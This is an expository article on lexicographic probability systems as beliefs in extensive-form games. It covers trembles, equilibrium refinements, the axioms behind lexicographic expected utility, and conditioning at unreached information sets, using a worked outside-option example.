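# Lexicographic probability systems as beliefs and strategies in extensive-form games

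## Game trees, unreached information sets and trembles

In noncooperative game theory, a lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of probability distributions that describes what one player believes about the others. The first distribution is the player's main theory of how they will act. The later ones matter only when the earlier ones leave a tie between the player's choices or when events have contradicted them. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) used such lists to replace "trembles", the mistakes of vanishingly small probability that theorists had used to separate credible equilibria from the rest. These systems matter most in games that unfold over time, where a player may have to act after something that nobody expected.

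### Strategies in a tree

Theorists draw an extensive-form game as a tree. Play begins at the root. Each decision node is a point where one player moves, each branch is a possible move, and each endpoint gives a payoff for every player. Chance events are represented by nodes where "Nature" moves with stated probabilities. Players often do not see everything that has happened, so theorists group each player's nodes into information sets. A player who has to move knows which information set they are in, but not which node within it. Every node in an information set must therefore offer the same moves. Otherwise, as Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) observe in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, the player could work out the node from the available moves.

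Most of the theory assumes perfect recall: players remember everything they once knew, including their own past moves. In the tree, this means that all paths to a given information set pass through the same earlier information sets of the player who moves there and contain the same moves by that player.

A pure strategy names one move at each of a player's information sets, even those that the player's own earlier moves rule out. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, while a behaviour strategy randomises over moves independently at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, which gives the same distribution over endpoints whatever the opponents do. Its probabilities are conditional probabilities computed from the mixed strategy. Suppose a player stops at once with probability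 0.8, continues and then goes up with probability 0.15, and continues and then goes down with probability 0.05. The equivalent behaviour strategy continues with probability 0.2 and, at the later information set, goes up with probability 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. If the player were certain to stop, this calculation would divide zero by zero, and the mixed strategy would not determine the probabilities at the later information set.

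The normal form of a game is a table of the payoffs from every combination of pure strategies, as though the players chose their strategies simultaneously and in advance. A Nash equilibrium is a profile (one strategy for each player) from which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1994) calls such a profile "self-enforcing", meaning that if someone recommends it to the players, none of them has an incentive to deviate. A strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against everything the opponents might do and strictly better against something. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy, pure or mixed, weakly dominates it. Nash equilibrium does not require admissibility, which is why many of the doubtful equilibria below qualify as Nash equilibria.

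### The outside-option game

In most equilibria of most trees, some information sets have probability zero. Play never reaches them if everyone follows the profile, so even a foolish plan for what to do there doesn't reduce its owner's payoff. But the other players choose their own moves in view of that plan. In a small example from Hillas and Kohlberg, player 1 can end the game with payoffs (2, 5), where player 1's payoff comes first, or pass the move to player 2, who then picks either (4, 1) or (0, 0). In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 ends the game because player 2 plans to pick (0, 0). That choice would give player 2 a payoff of 0 instead of 1, but she never has to make it because player 1 doesn't pass her the move.

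Reinhard Selten identified the defect in 1965. His first solution, subgame perfection, requires that the profile also be an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that is a game on its own. Player 2's node in the example begins a subgame, so she must choose (4, 1) there, which rules out the bad equilibrium.

This solution no longer works when player 2 does not know where in the tree she is. In the running example, player 1 chooses Out, L or R. If he chooses Out, the game ends and both players get 2. Otherwise, player 2 chooses l or r, knowing that he did not choose Out but not whether he played L or R.

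| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Player 2's only information set contains two nodes, so neither begins a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Let q be the probability that player 2 plays l. Player 1 then gets 2 from Out, 3q from L and 1 − q from R. R gives at most 1, so it is always worse than Out, and player 1 never plays it in equilibrium. Out is therefore a best reply exactly when 3q is at most 2, which means q is at most 2/3. Player 2 gets 2 after Out whatever she had planned, so Out with any q from 0 to 2/3 is a Nash equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is (L, l), with payoffs (3, 1), because if player 1 puts any weight on L and none on R, player 2's only best reply is l, and player 1 then strictly prefers L to Out.

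Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, study a class of two-player games with an outside option, in which only one equilibrium of the game after entry gives player 1 a higher payoff than staying out. In every game in the class, the Nash equilibria consist of a connected family in which player 1 stays out and a single equilibrium in which he enters and gets that higher payoff.

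Suppose player 2 has to move, and let μ be the probability she gives to L. Her expected payoff is μ from l and 3(1 − μ) from r, so l is optimal only if μ is at least 3/4. Bayes' rule gives μ as the probability of L divided by the probability of L or R. When player 1 is certain to choose Out, this is zero divided by zero, so every μ from 0 to 1 is compatible with the equilibrium probabilities. Yet the equilibrium depends on μ. If μ is below 3/4, player 2 should play r and player 1 is right to stay out. If μ is above 3/4, she should play l, and he has given up a payoff of 3 by staying out. At exactly 3/4 she is indifferent and may mix, which the equilibria with q strictly between 0 and 2/3 require.

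There is a good argument that μ ought to be high. Player 1 could have had a sure 2 by staying out, and R never gives him more than 1, so if he gave up the 2 he presumably meant to play L. Hillas and Kohlberg reason this way about a similar game with slightly different payoffs and conclude that staying out cannot be self-enforcing there. Theorists call this argument forward induction, and the search for a solution that respects it was one motive for the later theory of stable sets of equilibria. The argument depends on how player 2 should interpret an unexpected move, which the definition of Nash equilibrium does not specify.

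### Trembles

The older remedy was to replace the zero probabilities with small positive ones. Suppose player 1 intends Out but plays L with probability aε and R with probability bε, where a and b are fixed positive numbers and ε is tiny. Player 2's information set now has positive probability, and ε cancels in Bayes' rule, giving μ = a/(a + b). Letting ε shrink to zero restores the original equilibrium but leaves this belief unchanged. Equal trembles give μ = 1/2, which supports r, while trembles three times as frequent towards L give μ = 3/4, which makes player 2 indifferent. If the tremble towards R is of order ε² and the one towards L is of order ε, μ tends to 1 and player 2 must play l. Player 2's belief therefore depends on the relative sizes of the trembles, and the main refinements of Nash equilibrium differ in how they restrict those sizes or the way players respond to them.

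Selten introduced the method of trembles in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), where he conceded that he had used the word "perfect" too early for his 1965 concept. In his revised definition, a profile is a perfect equilibrium if some sequence of completely mixed profiles, which give every move positive probability, converges to it and the behaviour it prescribes at each information set is optimal against every profile in the sequence. Every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect equilibrium. Theorists also apply the definition to the normal form, where the perfect equilibria of a two-player game are exactly its equilibria in admissible strategies.

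Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) restricts how likely mistakes are relative to each other. If one strategy is strictly worse for a player than another, the player must use the worse one at most ε times as often. A proper equilibrium is a limit of completely mixed profiles that obey this rule as ε goes to zero, so more harmful mistakes become vanishingly rare relative to less harmful ones.

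*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) makes beliefs part of the solution. It defines an assessment as a behaviour strategy profile together with a probability distribution over the nodes of each information set. An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it is consistent and every player's behaviour is optimal at every information set, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies. It is consistent if it is the limit of a sequence of completely mixed profiles, each paired with the beliefs that Bayes' rule derives from it.

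Eric van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). As in Selten's definition, behaviour at each information set must be optimal along a sequence of trembles, but players allow only for the trembles of others and assume they will carry out their own later plans correctly. Govindan and Wilson (2025) use the concept as their test of backward induction in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*.

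Which strategies count as equilibria can depend on whose trembles a player allows for, as two small games in Blume and Meier's *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019) show. In the first, a single player can take a payoff of 1 immediately or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Perfect equilibrium requires taking the 1 immediately, because the player might slip at the second choice. Quasi-perfect equilibrium also allows moving on, which Blume and Meier find odd in a world where mistakes are possible. In the second game, player 1 can keep a choice between 1 for both players and 0 for both, or hand it to player 2. Handing it over is part of a perfect equilibrium if player 1 thinks player 2 is less likely to slip than he is. Quasi-perfect equilibrium excludes this strategy because keeping the choice and taking the 1 weakly dominates it.

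Such disagreements occur only when payoffs tie. In *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen complete a proof that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, meaning games whose payoffs lie outside a lower-dimensional set of exceptional cases.

None of the four definitions removes Out from the running example. Every equilibrium in the Out family is perfect. Equal trembles support the one with q = 0, and trembles in the ratio of three to one support the rest. Because each player has only one information set, these equilibria are also quasi-perfect, and they are sequential too. Properness removes some of them but keeps the outcome. If player 2 plays r, player 1 would get 1 from R and 0 from L, so R is the less harmful mistake and must be far more frequent. Then μ tends to 0, and r is the right reply. If q is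 above 1/4, L is the less harmful mistake, so μ tends to 1 and player 2 should switch to l for certain. Of the equilibria in which player 1 stays out, only those with q = 0 and q = 1/4 are proper. At q = 1/4, L and R give player 1 the same payoff, so their trembles can be in any ratio.

### Mistakes and beliefs

It is less clear what a tremble represents. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, Selten's original idea was that players may come close to rationality but never reach it, so some chance of a mistake always remains. Robert Aumann went further in 1987 and wrote that "true rationality requires 'noise'". Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They argue that if players make mistakes with certain probabilities, a theorist can include those probabilities in the game tree, so a theory that also covers games without mistakes is more general. They also mention another interpretation, in which trembles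 represent a player's slight strategic uncertainty about what the others will do.

Trembles do not work as ordinary beliefs do, which counts against interpreting them as beliefs. Blume (1986) illustrates this in *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* with a two-by-two game. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Both get 2 from Top and Left, and both get 1 from anything else. Bottom and Right form a Nash equilibrium that is not perfect, since the slightest chance of Left makes Top better. If player 1's payoff from Top against Right is lowered to 1 − ε, and so is player 2's payoff from Left against Bottom, each player strictly prefers the equilibrium strategy, and the pair is perfect for every positive ε.

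Suppose player 1 actually believes that Left has probability 0.01, and ε is 0.001. His expected payoff is then about 1.009 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so he should play Top. Perfect equilibrium still accepts Bottom because the trembles in its definition can be arbitrarily small, so they never outweigh a strict preference. They matter only when the player's main theory leaves him exactly indifferent. No single probability distribution can give the chance of Left this role, because a positive probability sometimes outweighs a small gain and a zero probability cannot break a tie.

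Sequential equilibrium specifies beliefs explicitly, but its consistency condition still defines them as limits of trembles. Kreps and Wilson offered a more basic justification, claiming that consistent beliefs are "structurally consistent". This means roughly that at each unreached information set the belief follows by Bayes' rule from some alternative hypothesis about the strategies in play. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that the claim is false. Hillas and Kohlberg accept that this justification fails but think the consequences are limited, and they cite later work that derives consistency from more natural assumptions about how players assess a game.

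Blume required that a refinement be justified in decision-theoretic terms, by what the players prefer and believe. A sequence of trembles does not meet this requirement, because it is a mathematical device for obtaining a ratio. It contains more detail than the resulting belief depends on. In the outside-option game, trembles of ε towards R and ε² towards L give player 2 the same belief as trembles of ε and ε³, and nobody would want to say which sequence she has in mind. Her belief about what player 1 has done, once he has failed to choose Out, also appears only as a by-product of the limit. Blume and his co-authors replaced the sequence with an ordered list of theories, which makes that belief part of the description of the game.

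## What a lexicographic probability system is

Decision theorists usually derive a person's beliefs from the person's preferences. They state axioms for how someone ranks uncertain options, then prove that anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, kept this method and weakened one axiom. Because their lists of distributions are derived from choices a person would make, they have the justification that sequences of trembles lack.

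### The Archimedean axiom

The theory starts from a finite set of states, exactly one of which is true. An act assigns a lottery over consequences to each state. In a game, a player's states are the strategies the opponents might use, and each of the player's own strategies is an act. If x and z are acts and α is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture αx + (1 − α)z is the act that, in each state, gives x's lottery with probability α and z's lottery otherwise.

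Ordinary expected utility in this setting, which Anscombe and Aumann introduced in 1963, rests on five axioms. First, the person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive. Second, mixing two acts with a third in the same proportion does not change which is better. Third, the person strictly prefers some act to some other. Fourth, two lotteries rank the same way in every state that matters to the person. Fifth, under the Archimedean axiom, if act x is better than y and y is better than z, there are numbers α and β, with 0 < α < β < 1, such that βx + (1 − β)z is better than y and αx + (1 − α)z is worse than y. No matter how good x is or how bad z is, a mixture of the two is better than y if the chance of z is small enough, and worse than y if the chance of x is small enough.

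Anyone who obeys all five axioms has a utility function and a single probability distribution. If that distribution gives a state probability zero, the person does not care what happens there. Blume and colleagues trace two defects to this indifference. The person may choose a weakly dominated act, because the only states in which it does worse have probability zero. The person also has no usable beliefs to guide a choice if such a state turns out to be true. A theorist could forbid zero probabilities, but then no player could be certain of an opponent's strategy, as players are in a pure-strategy equilibrium.

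As an example of behaviour that the Archimedean axiom rules out, they describe someone betting on a die that might come to rest on an edge. She gives each of the six faces probability 1/6. She considers the twelve edges, each with probability 1/12, only if the faces leave two bets tied. Bet x pays v dollars if the die shows face 1. Bet y pays one dollar if it shows face 2 or lands on any edge. Her utility equals the money she wins. She takes x whenever v is above 1 and y otherwise, so no value of v makes her indifferent.

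Her preferences violate the Archimedean axiom. She ranks the version of x that pays 2 dollars above y, and y above the version that pays 1 dollar. The axiom requires some mixture of the two versions, with a small positive share α of the better one, to be worse than y. But every such mixture is worth 1 + α dollars on face 1, which is more than 1, so she prefers it to y.

Blume and colleagues therefore impose the Archimedean property only on acts that differ in just one state. The die bettor meets this condition because she trades off prizes on face 1 against each other in the ordinary way. Infinite differences in importance can arise only between states.

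If the axiom is removed altogether, a person choosing among gambles with known probabilities may need a hierarchy of utility functions, as Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) describe in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*. John Chipman used such a hierarchy to model an investor who first minimises the probability of ruin and considers expected wealth only among portfolios that are equally safe. Under the weaker axiom of 1991, the person has a single utility function and a hierarchy of beliefs. This suits game theory, where the payoffs are given and players are uncertain about what their opponents will do.

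### The representation

Write a lexicographic probability system (LPS) as p₀, p₁, …, p_K, where each entry is a probability distribution on the states. Let E₀, E₁ and so on stand for expectations under these distributions. Blume and colleagues prove that a person satisfies the weakened axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and an LPS such that x is at least as good as y exactly when

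(E₀u(x), E₁u(x), …, E_Ku(x)) ≥_L (E₀u(y), E₁u(y), …, E_Ku(y)).

The symbol ≥_L stands for lexicographic order, which compares vectors by the first entry where they differ, just as a dictionary orders words by the first letter where they differ. Even a small advantage at an earlier level outweighs any loss at later levels. Ordinary expected utility is the case with one level.

In outline, the proof replaces each act by its list of utilities, one for each state. These lists are points in a space with one dimension per state, and a theorem that Hausner published in 1954 supplies linear functions that rank them lexicographically. Each function assigns a weight to each state. No weight in the first function can be negative, because a gain in that state would then make an act worse. After rescaling, the first function's weights are the probabilities at level 0. Later functions may have negative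 weights, but adding multiples of the earlier functions removes them without changing the ranking.

The outside-option game illustrates the rule. Suppose player 2 is sure that player 1 will choose Out, thinks R is the next most plausible choice, and considers L only after R. Her LPS and the payoffs she expects from her two strategies are as follows.

| Level | Out | L | R | l earns | r earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
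| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Her expected payoffs are (2, 0, 1) from l and (2, 3, 0) from r. They tie at level 0, and r is better at level 1, so she chooses r even though l is better at level 2. If we swap levels 1 and 2, the payoffs become (2, 1, 0) from l and (2, 0, 3) from r, and she chooses l. This reordered list expresses the forward-induction argument. She might also hold a two-level LPS whose second distribution is (0, μ, 1 − μ). At level 1, l then gives μ and r gives 3(1 − μ), so the threshold is 3/4, as it was with trembles.

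Trembles of ε towards R and ε² towards L no longer differ from trembles of ε towards R and ε³ towards L, since both correspond to the list in the table. But the axioms permit all these lists, including the one under which player 1 stays out and the one under which he enters. Refining Nash equilibrium therefore requires further restrictions on which lists the players may hold.

### Full support and admissibility

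In the die example, the eight corners have probability zero at both levels, so the bettor ignores them. She could add a third level that gives each corner probability 1/8. Her LPS would then have full support, meaning that every state has positive probability at some level. Blume and colleagues obtain full support by strengthening one axiom so that two lotteries must rank the same way in every state, with no exception for states that the person disregards.

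Full support guarantees admissible choices. Suppose x does at least as well as y in every state and strictly better in state s. Then the expected utility of x is at least that of y at every level, and strictly higher at the first level where s has positive probability. The player therefore prefers x, because it has the higher expected utility at the first level where the two differ. This holds even if s has probability zero at level 0, so a player can be certain, in the everyday sense, that an opponent will not play some strategy and still reject a choice that is weakly dominated because it does worse against that strategy.

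In Blume's two-by-two game from 1986, player 1 expects Right, and Top beats Bottom only against Left. If his beliefs are an LPS with Right at level 0 and Left at level 1, Top earns (1, 2) and Bottom earns (1, 1), so he plays Top. If his payoff from Top against Right falls to 1 − ε, for any positive ε, Top earns (1 − ε, 2) and he plays Bottom. No single distribution produces both choices for every positive ε. Blume called beliefs that break ties this way "second order" theories.

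*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) applies the same device outside game theory, to a designer, such as a monopolist or an auctioneer, who does not know the buyers' types and wants to protect the worst-case payoff. Many designs achieve the same worst-case payoff, but some are weakly dominated. If the designer's LPS has full support and puts only worst-case types at level 0, every design that is optimal under the LPS maximizes the worst-case payoff and is admissible.

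### Different lists, same preferences

Several LPSs can represent the same preferences. In Blume's minimal two-state example, the list (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) leads to the same choices as (1/2, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4), because (3/4, 1/4) is the average of (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0). When two acts tie at level 0, averaging the level 0 distribution into the next one doesn't change how the acts are ranked.

In general, a theorist may replace the distribution at level k by any combination a₀p₀ + a₁p₁ + … + a_kp_k that is still a probability distribution, without changing any preference, provided a_k is positive. The other coefficients may be positive, negative or zero. If x and y first differ at level k, all the earlier differences are zero, so the new difference at level k is a_k times the old one and has the same sign. Player 2's list in the outside-option game is therefore equivalent to (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 0,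 1/2), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The advantage of r over l is 0, 3, −1 under the original list and 0, 1.5, 2/3 under the new one. The last entry changes sign, but this doesn't affect the choice because the second entry already favors r.

Blume and colleagues prove that, among lists of the shortest possible length, these are the only changes that preserve preferences. Only level 0 is unique, so two lists can look very different and still represent the same preferences. This makes it harder to define when two LPSs are close.

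Longer lists contain redundant levels, such as repeated distributions. If a distribution is a linear combination of the earlier ones, two acts that tie at all the earlier levels must also tie at that level, so deleting it changes no choices. The remaining distributions are linearly independent vectors with one coordinate per state, so there can be at most as many of them as there are states. Player 2's three-level list on three states is therefore as long as a list on three states ever needs to be. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, proves the same bound, treating two LPSs as equivalent when they rank all real-valued payoffs identically. The bound applies to one person's choices, and a list that several players share raises separate questions.

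The limit also has a geometric explanation, which Blume and colleagues sketch for the parallel case of a hierarchy of utilities. The differences between better options and worse ones form a convex cone that does not contain the origin, so every difference lies either on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin or on the hyperplane itself. That hyperplane gives the first criterion, and the differences lying on it are the ties that the criterion leaves. A second hyperplane then separates the ties, and so on. Each step lowers the dimension by at least one, so the process stops.

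### Disjoint supports

Halpern shows that two different LPSs never represent the same preferences if each has disjoint supports, meaning that no state has positive probability at more than one level. Blume and colleagues call such LPSs lexicographic conditional probability systems. The die bettor's three levels of faces, edges and corners are an example, and so is player 2's list in the table above. In these systems, each later level can be read as the belief the person would hold after learning that all the earlier theories were wrong.

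Deriving such lists from preferences requires an axiom of intermediate strength. An event S is infinitely more likely than a separate event T if, whenever the person prefers x to y given S, they still prefer x to y when T is also possible, whatever x and y yield in T. The axiom requires a partition of the states into cells such that the full Archimedean property holds within each cell and each cell is infinitely more likely than the next. Together with the other axioms, this gives a unique LPS in which the first cell is the support of level 0, the second is the support of level 1, and so on.

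Their coin example shows how overlapping supports interfere with likelihood comparisons. The states are heads, tails and edge, and the list is (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2). Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than edge, but the event "heads or tails" is not. The payoffs (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) tie at level 0, and the first act wins at level 1, by 1 to 1/2. If the second act also pays 2 on edge, it earns 3/2 at level 1 and wins. The payoff on edge can reverse the comparison because level 1 gives positive probability to both heads and edge.

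A theorist can remove the overlap by splitting heads into heads from a fair toss and heads from a rigged one, with the rigged toss appearing only at level 1. Blume and colleagues reject this as a general solution. If nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so no choice could reveal the beliefs in question.

Eddie Dekel helped devise the intermediate axiom but later criticised it. In *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption*, Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016) write that it "has a flavor of reverse-engineering", because it states only that the supports are disjoint and gives no further reason to accept this. They also find nothing odd in theories whose supports overlap. For example, someone may be confident that a coin is fair and hold, as a second hypothesis, that it favours heads, and both theories give heads and tails positive probability.

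They add that the levels of a belief can have disjoint supports overall but overlap when an analyst looks at only part of the belief. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. At level 0, an observer expects both to mix equally between A and B. At level 1, the observer expects either (A, C) or (C, A), with equal probability. No pair of actions has positive probability at both levels. But for one player's action alone, level 0 gives A and B probability 1/2 each and level 1 gives A and C probability 1/2 each, so the supports overlap at A. An analyst who treats the beliefs in one game as part of a player's wider beliefs therefore cannot require disjoint supports within the game.

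Some equilibria also require overlapping supports. In their second 1991 paper, Blume and colleagues describe a game with a single Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 mixes between Top and Bottom, while player 2 plays Left and Centre with equal probability and never plays Right. Player 1 must be indifferent between Top and Bottom at every level. With full support and disjoint supports, his level 1 would have to put probability 1 on Right. Top is strictly better against Right, so he would stop mixing and the equilibrium would fail. Putting some of level 1's probability on Centre as well as Right restores his indifference, but then Centre appears at two levels. Disjoint-support lists are easier to interpret and compare, but the general class is the right one for refinements that apply to the normal form.

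### From levels to trembles

Two results in the second 1991 paper connect LPSs with the older method. The first turns a list into trembles. Take small positive numbers r₁, r₂, …, one fewer than there are levels, and form the nested mixture

(1 − r₁)p₀ + r₁[(1 − r₂)p₁ + r₂[(1 − r₃)p₂ + …]].

This mixture is a single probability distribution that puts most of its weight on level 0, most of the remainder on level 1, and so on. If the LPS has full support, the mixture gives every state positive probability. Blume and colleagues prove that for any finite set of acts there is a sequence of such mixtures, with all the r's going to zero, under which ordinary expected utility gives the same strict rankings of the acts as the LPS.

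To prove this, suppose x first beats y at level k, by an amount B. Let W be the smallest difference between x's utility and y's in any state, which may be negative, and let r be the share that the mixture gives to everything after level k. The earlier levels tie and cancel, so x's lead under the mixture is, up to a positive factor, at least (1 − r)B + rW. This is positive once r is small enough. If there are finitely many acts, the smallest of these thresholds for r works for every pair. Conversely, suppose x leads y under the mixtures all along a sequence of r's that goes to zero. Then y cannot be ahead at the first level where they differ, because by the same inequality y would eventually lead under the mixtures.

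For player 2's list on (Out, L, R), the mixture is (1 − r₁, r₁r₂, r₁(1 − r₂)). Her gain from choosing r over l is 3r₁(1 − r₂) − r₁r₂, or r₁(3 − 4r₂). The mixture agrees with the LPS whenever r₂ is below 3/4, regardless of the size of r₁.

Blume's two-by-two game shows why the set of acts must be finite. When Top yields 1 − ε against Right, Bottom is better than Top under the LPS, but it is better under the mixture only if r₁ is below ε/(1 + ε). If player 1 had a version of Top for every positive ε, no positive r₁ would be small enough for all of them.

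An act that is optimal under an LPS eventually does better than any act that is not, however the r's approach zero. Kambhampati uses this version of a result from Mailath, Samuelson and Swinkels (1997). Someone who holds an LPS therefore behaves like the limit of a family of ordinary Bayesians with slightly different priors.

Infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than every positive real number, make the limit unnecessary. Blume and colleagues show that their axioms, with the stronger condition that yields full support, are equivalent to expected utility under one distribution whose probabilities may include infinitesimals. For three levels, Halpern writes this distribution as (1 − ε − ε²)p₀ + εp₁ + ε²p₂ and proves that on a finite set any infinitesimal ε gives the same preferences. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander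 (2025) drop the Archimedean requirement and show that any complete and coherent ranking of gambles, on finite or infinite sets, can be represented by expectations that may take infinitesimal values.

### From trembles to levels

The second result is a converse. From any sequence of probability distributions on a finite set, Blume and colleagues extract an LPS such that some subsequence consists of nested mixtures of the LPS's levels, with the r's going to zero. They first choose a subsequence that converges and call its limit p₀. From each distribution in the subsequence, they subtract the largest multiple of p₀ that leaves no negative entries, then rescale the remainder so that it sums to one. These remainders form a new sequence, which has a convergent subsequence with limit p₁. They repeat the subtraction with p₁, and continue in this way until nothing is left.

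Each subtraction uses up at least one state completely, because if every state in the support of p₀ still had something left, a larger multiple could have been subtracted. Each round therefore starts with fewer states than the one before, so the procedure ends, and there are at most as many levels as states.

As t goes to zero, the trembles (1 − t − t², t², t) on (Out, L, R) converge to (1, 0, 0), which becomes level 0. Subtracting 1 − t − t² times level 0 leaves (0, t², t), whose total is r₁ = t + t². Dividing by r₁ gives (0, t/(1 + t), 1/(1 + t)), which converges to (0, 0, 1), so that is level 1. Subtracting 1/(1 + t) times level 1 leaves only L, with weight r₂ = t/(1 + t), so level 2 is (0, 1, 0). This is the same list with which player 2 chose r.

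| t | Trembles on (Out, L, R) | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.89, 0.01, 0.1) | 0.11 | 0.0909 |
| 0.01 | (0.9899, 0.0001, 0.01) | 0.0101 | 0.0099 |

Replacing t² by t³ changes r₂ but none of the three levels. The levels preserve the order of the trembles but not their speeds, which the r's contain and which don't affect player 2's preferences.

Overlapping supports arise in the same way. The distributions (1/2 + t, 1/2 − t) converge to (1/2, 1/2) as t goes to 0. The largest multiple of this limit that can be subtracted without making an entry negative is (1 − 2t)(1/2, 1/2), which leaves (2t, 0). Rescaling the remainder gives the list (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0). Any tremble away from a mixed strategy can produce a list like this, in which a state has positive probability in both the main theory and a distribution that breaks ties.

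Taking a subsequence can be necessary. For example, if R is the more frequent mistake at odd steps and L at even steps, the odd steps yield one LPS and the even steps yield another. When a player faces several opponents, the levels describe the opponents' strategies jointly, and mixing the levels need not make the opponents tremble independently.

Extraction also depends on having finitely many states. Halpern considers drawing a natural number at random, with every number equally likely. Infinitesimal probabilities can describe this by giving each number the same ε, but an LPS cannot. The first level to give any number positive probability would have to give every number the same probability, and the total would exceed one.

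## Beliefs at every information set

An LPS ranks whole strategies, as if the player chose one before the game began. In an extensive-form game, the player also needs a belief at every information set where they may have to move, including those that have probability zero under the first measure in the LPS. A single LPS supplies all these beliefs because each information set corresponds to an event, namely the set of opponents' strategies that allow play to reach it.

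### Conditioning a list

In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) says that the opponents' strategies allow an information set if play can reach it when the opponents follow them. Whether play does reach it also depends on the player's own moves. In the outside-option game, L and R allow player 2's information set and Out does not, so her conditioning event is {L, R}.

Under perfect recall, play reaches a player's information set whenever the player's strategy allows it and the opponents' strategies do too. Only the opponents' strategies determine which node in the set is reached, so a belief about those strategies is also a belief about the nodes.

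To condition an LPS on an event S, Blume and colleagues discard every level that gives S probability zero. They apply Bayes' rule to each remaining level, dividing the probability of each state in S by that level's probability of S. The resulting distributions, in their original order, form the conditional LPS, and the first is the player's belief at the information set. With full support, every nonempty event has positive probability at some level, so the belief always exists.

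In the outside-option game, player 2's list was Out, then R, then L.

| Original level | (Out, L, R) | Probability of {L, R} | Conditional on {L, R}: (L, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | discarded |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |

Her conditional list is R, then L, so she gives L probability μ = 0 and plays r. If her original list is Out, L, R instead, μ is 1 and she plays l.

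The equivalent list (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) requires more calculation with Bayes' rule. Level 1 gives {L, R} probability 1/2, all of it on R, so it becomes (0, 1). Level 2 gives the event probability 2/3 and becomes (1/2, 1/2). Player 2 again believes that player 1 chose R. Equivalent lists always give the same belief at each information set, even though their levels may differ. The lists differ only in how much of the earlier levels each level contains, and every level before the first one that gives S positive probability gives S probability zero.

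The procedure can also be justified in terms of preferences. A person prefers x to y given S if they prefer x to y after both acts are changed to agree outside S. The states outside S then add the same amount to both acts' expected utilities at every level, so they cancel. Dividing what remains by the level's probability of S doesn't affect the comparison, and a level where that probability is zero contributes nothing. Blume and colleagues conclude that the conditional LPS represents the person's preferences given S.

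A player who plans with a full-support LPS therefore never wants to abandon the plan. Suppose strategies s and t both allow an information set I, and s is optimal under the LPS but t does better under the conditional LPS at I. By perfect recall, we can build a strategy that follows t at I and the player's later information sets, and follows s everywhere else. This strategy earns the same as s if the opponents' strategies do not allow I, and the same as t if they do. It would therefore beat s under the original LPS, which contradicts the assumption that s is optimal.

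A strategy that is optimal under the list is therefore optimal against the player's belief at every information set the strategy allows. Siniscalchi calls this property weak sequential rationality. It is "weak" because it doesn't require optimality at information sets that the player's own strategy rules out. A strategy can have this property without being optimal under the list, because the belief at each information set uses only the first surviving level.

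### Conditional probability systems

An older approach starts from the conditional beliefs themselves. Alfréd Rényi gave it a rigorous mathematical form in 1955, and Roger Myerson applied it to games in 1986. A conditional probability system (CPS) assigns a probability distribution P(·|C) to every nonempty event C. Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet (2014), in *Conditional belief types*, list three requirements. P(C|C) equals 1, the probabilities of disjoint events add up, and the chain rule holds:

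P(E|C) = P(E|D) × P(D|C) whenever E is part of D and D is part of C.

If P(D|C) is positive, the chain rule is Bayes' rule. If P(D|C) is zero, both sides are zero and the rule does not determine P(E|D), just as Bayes' rule did not determine player 2's μ. A CPS specifies such beliefs directly instead of deriving them from the prior.

Any full-support LPS yields a CPS if, for each event, we take the first level that gives the event positive probability and condition that level on the event. In the other direction, Di Tillio and colleagues rebuild a list from a CPS. Level 0 is the belief given all the states. Each later level is the belief given that the true state lies outside the supports of all earlier levels, and the list ends when no states are left. The levels therefore always have disjoint supports. For Player 2's CPS, the rebuilt list is Out, then R, then L.

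Blume and colleagues stated without proof that CPSs and disjoint-support LPSs match one to one on a finite set, and Peter Hammond proved it in 1994. Halpern shows that the match on a finite set remains one to one when a person can condition on only some events, if two requirements hold. A person who can condition on an event U must also be able to condition on every larger event, and on the intersection of U and V whenever V has positive probability given U.

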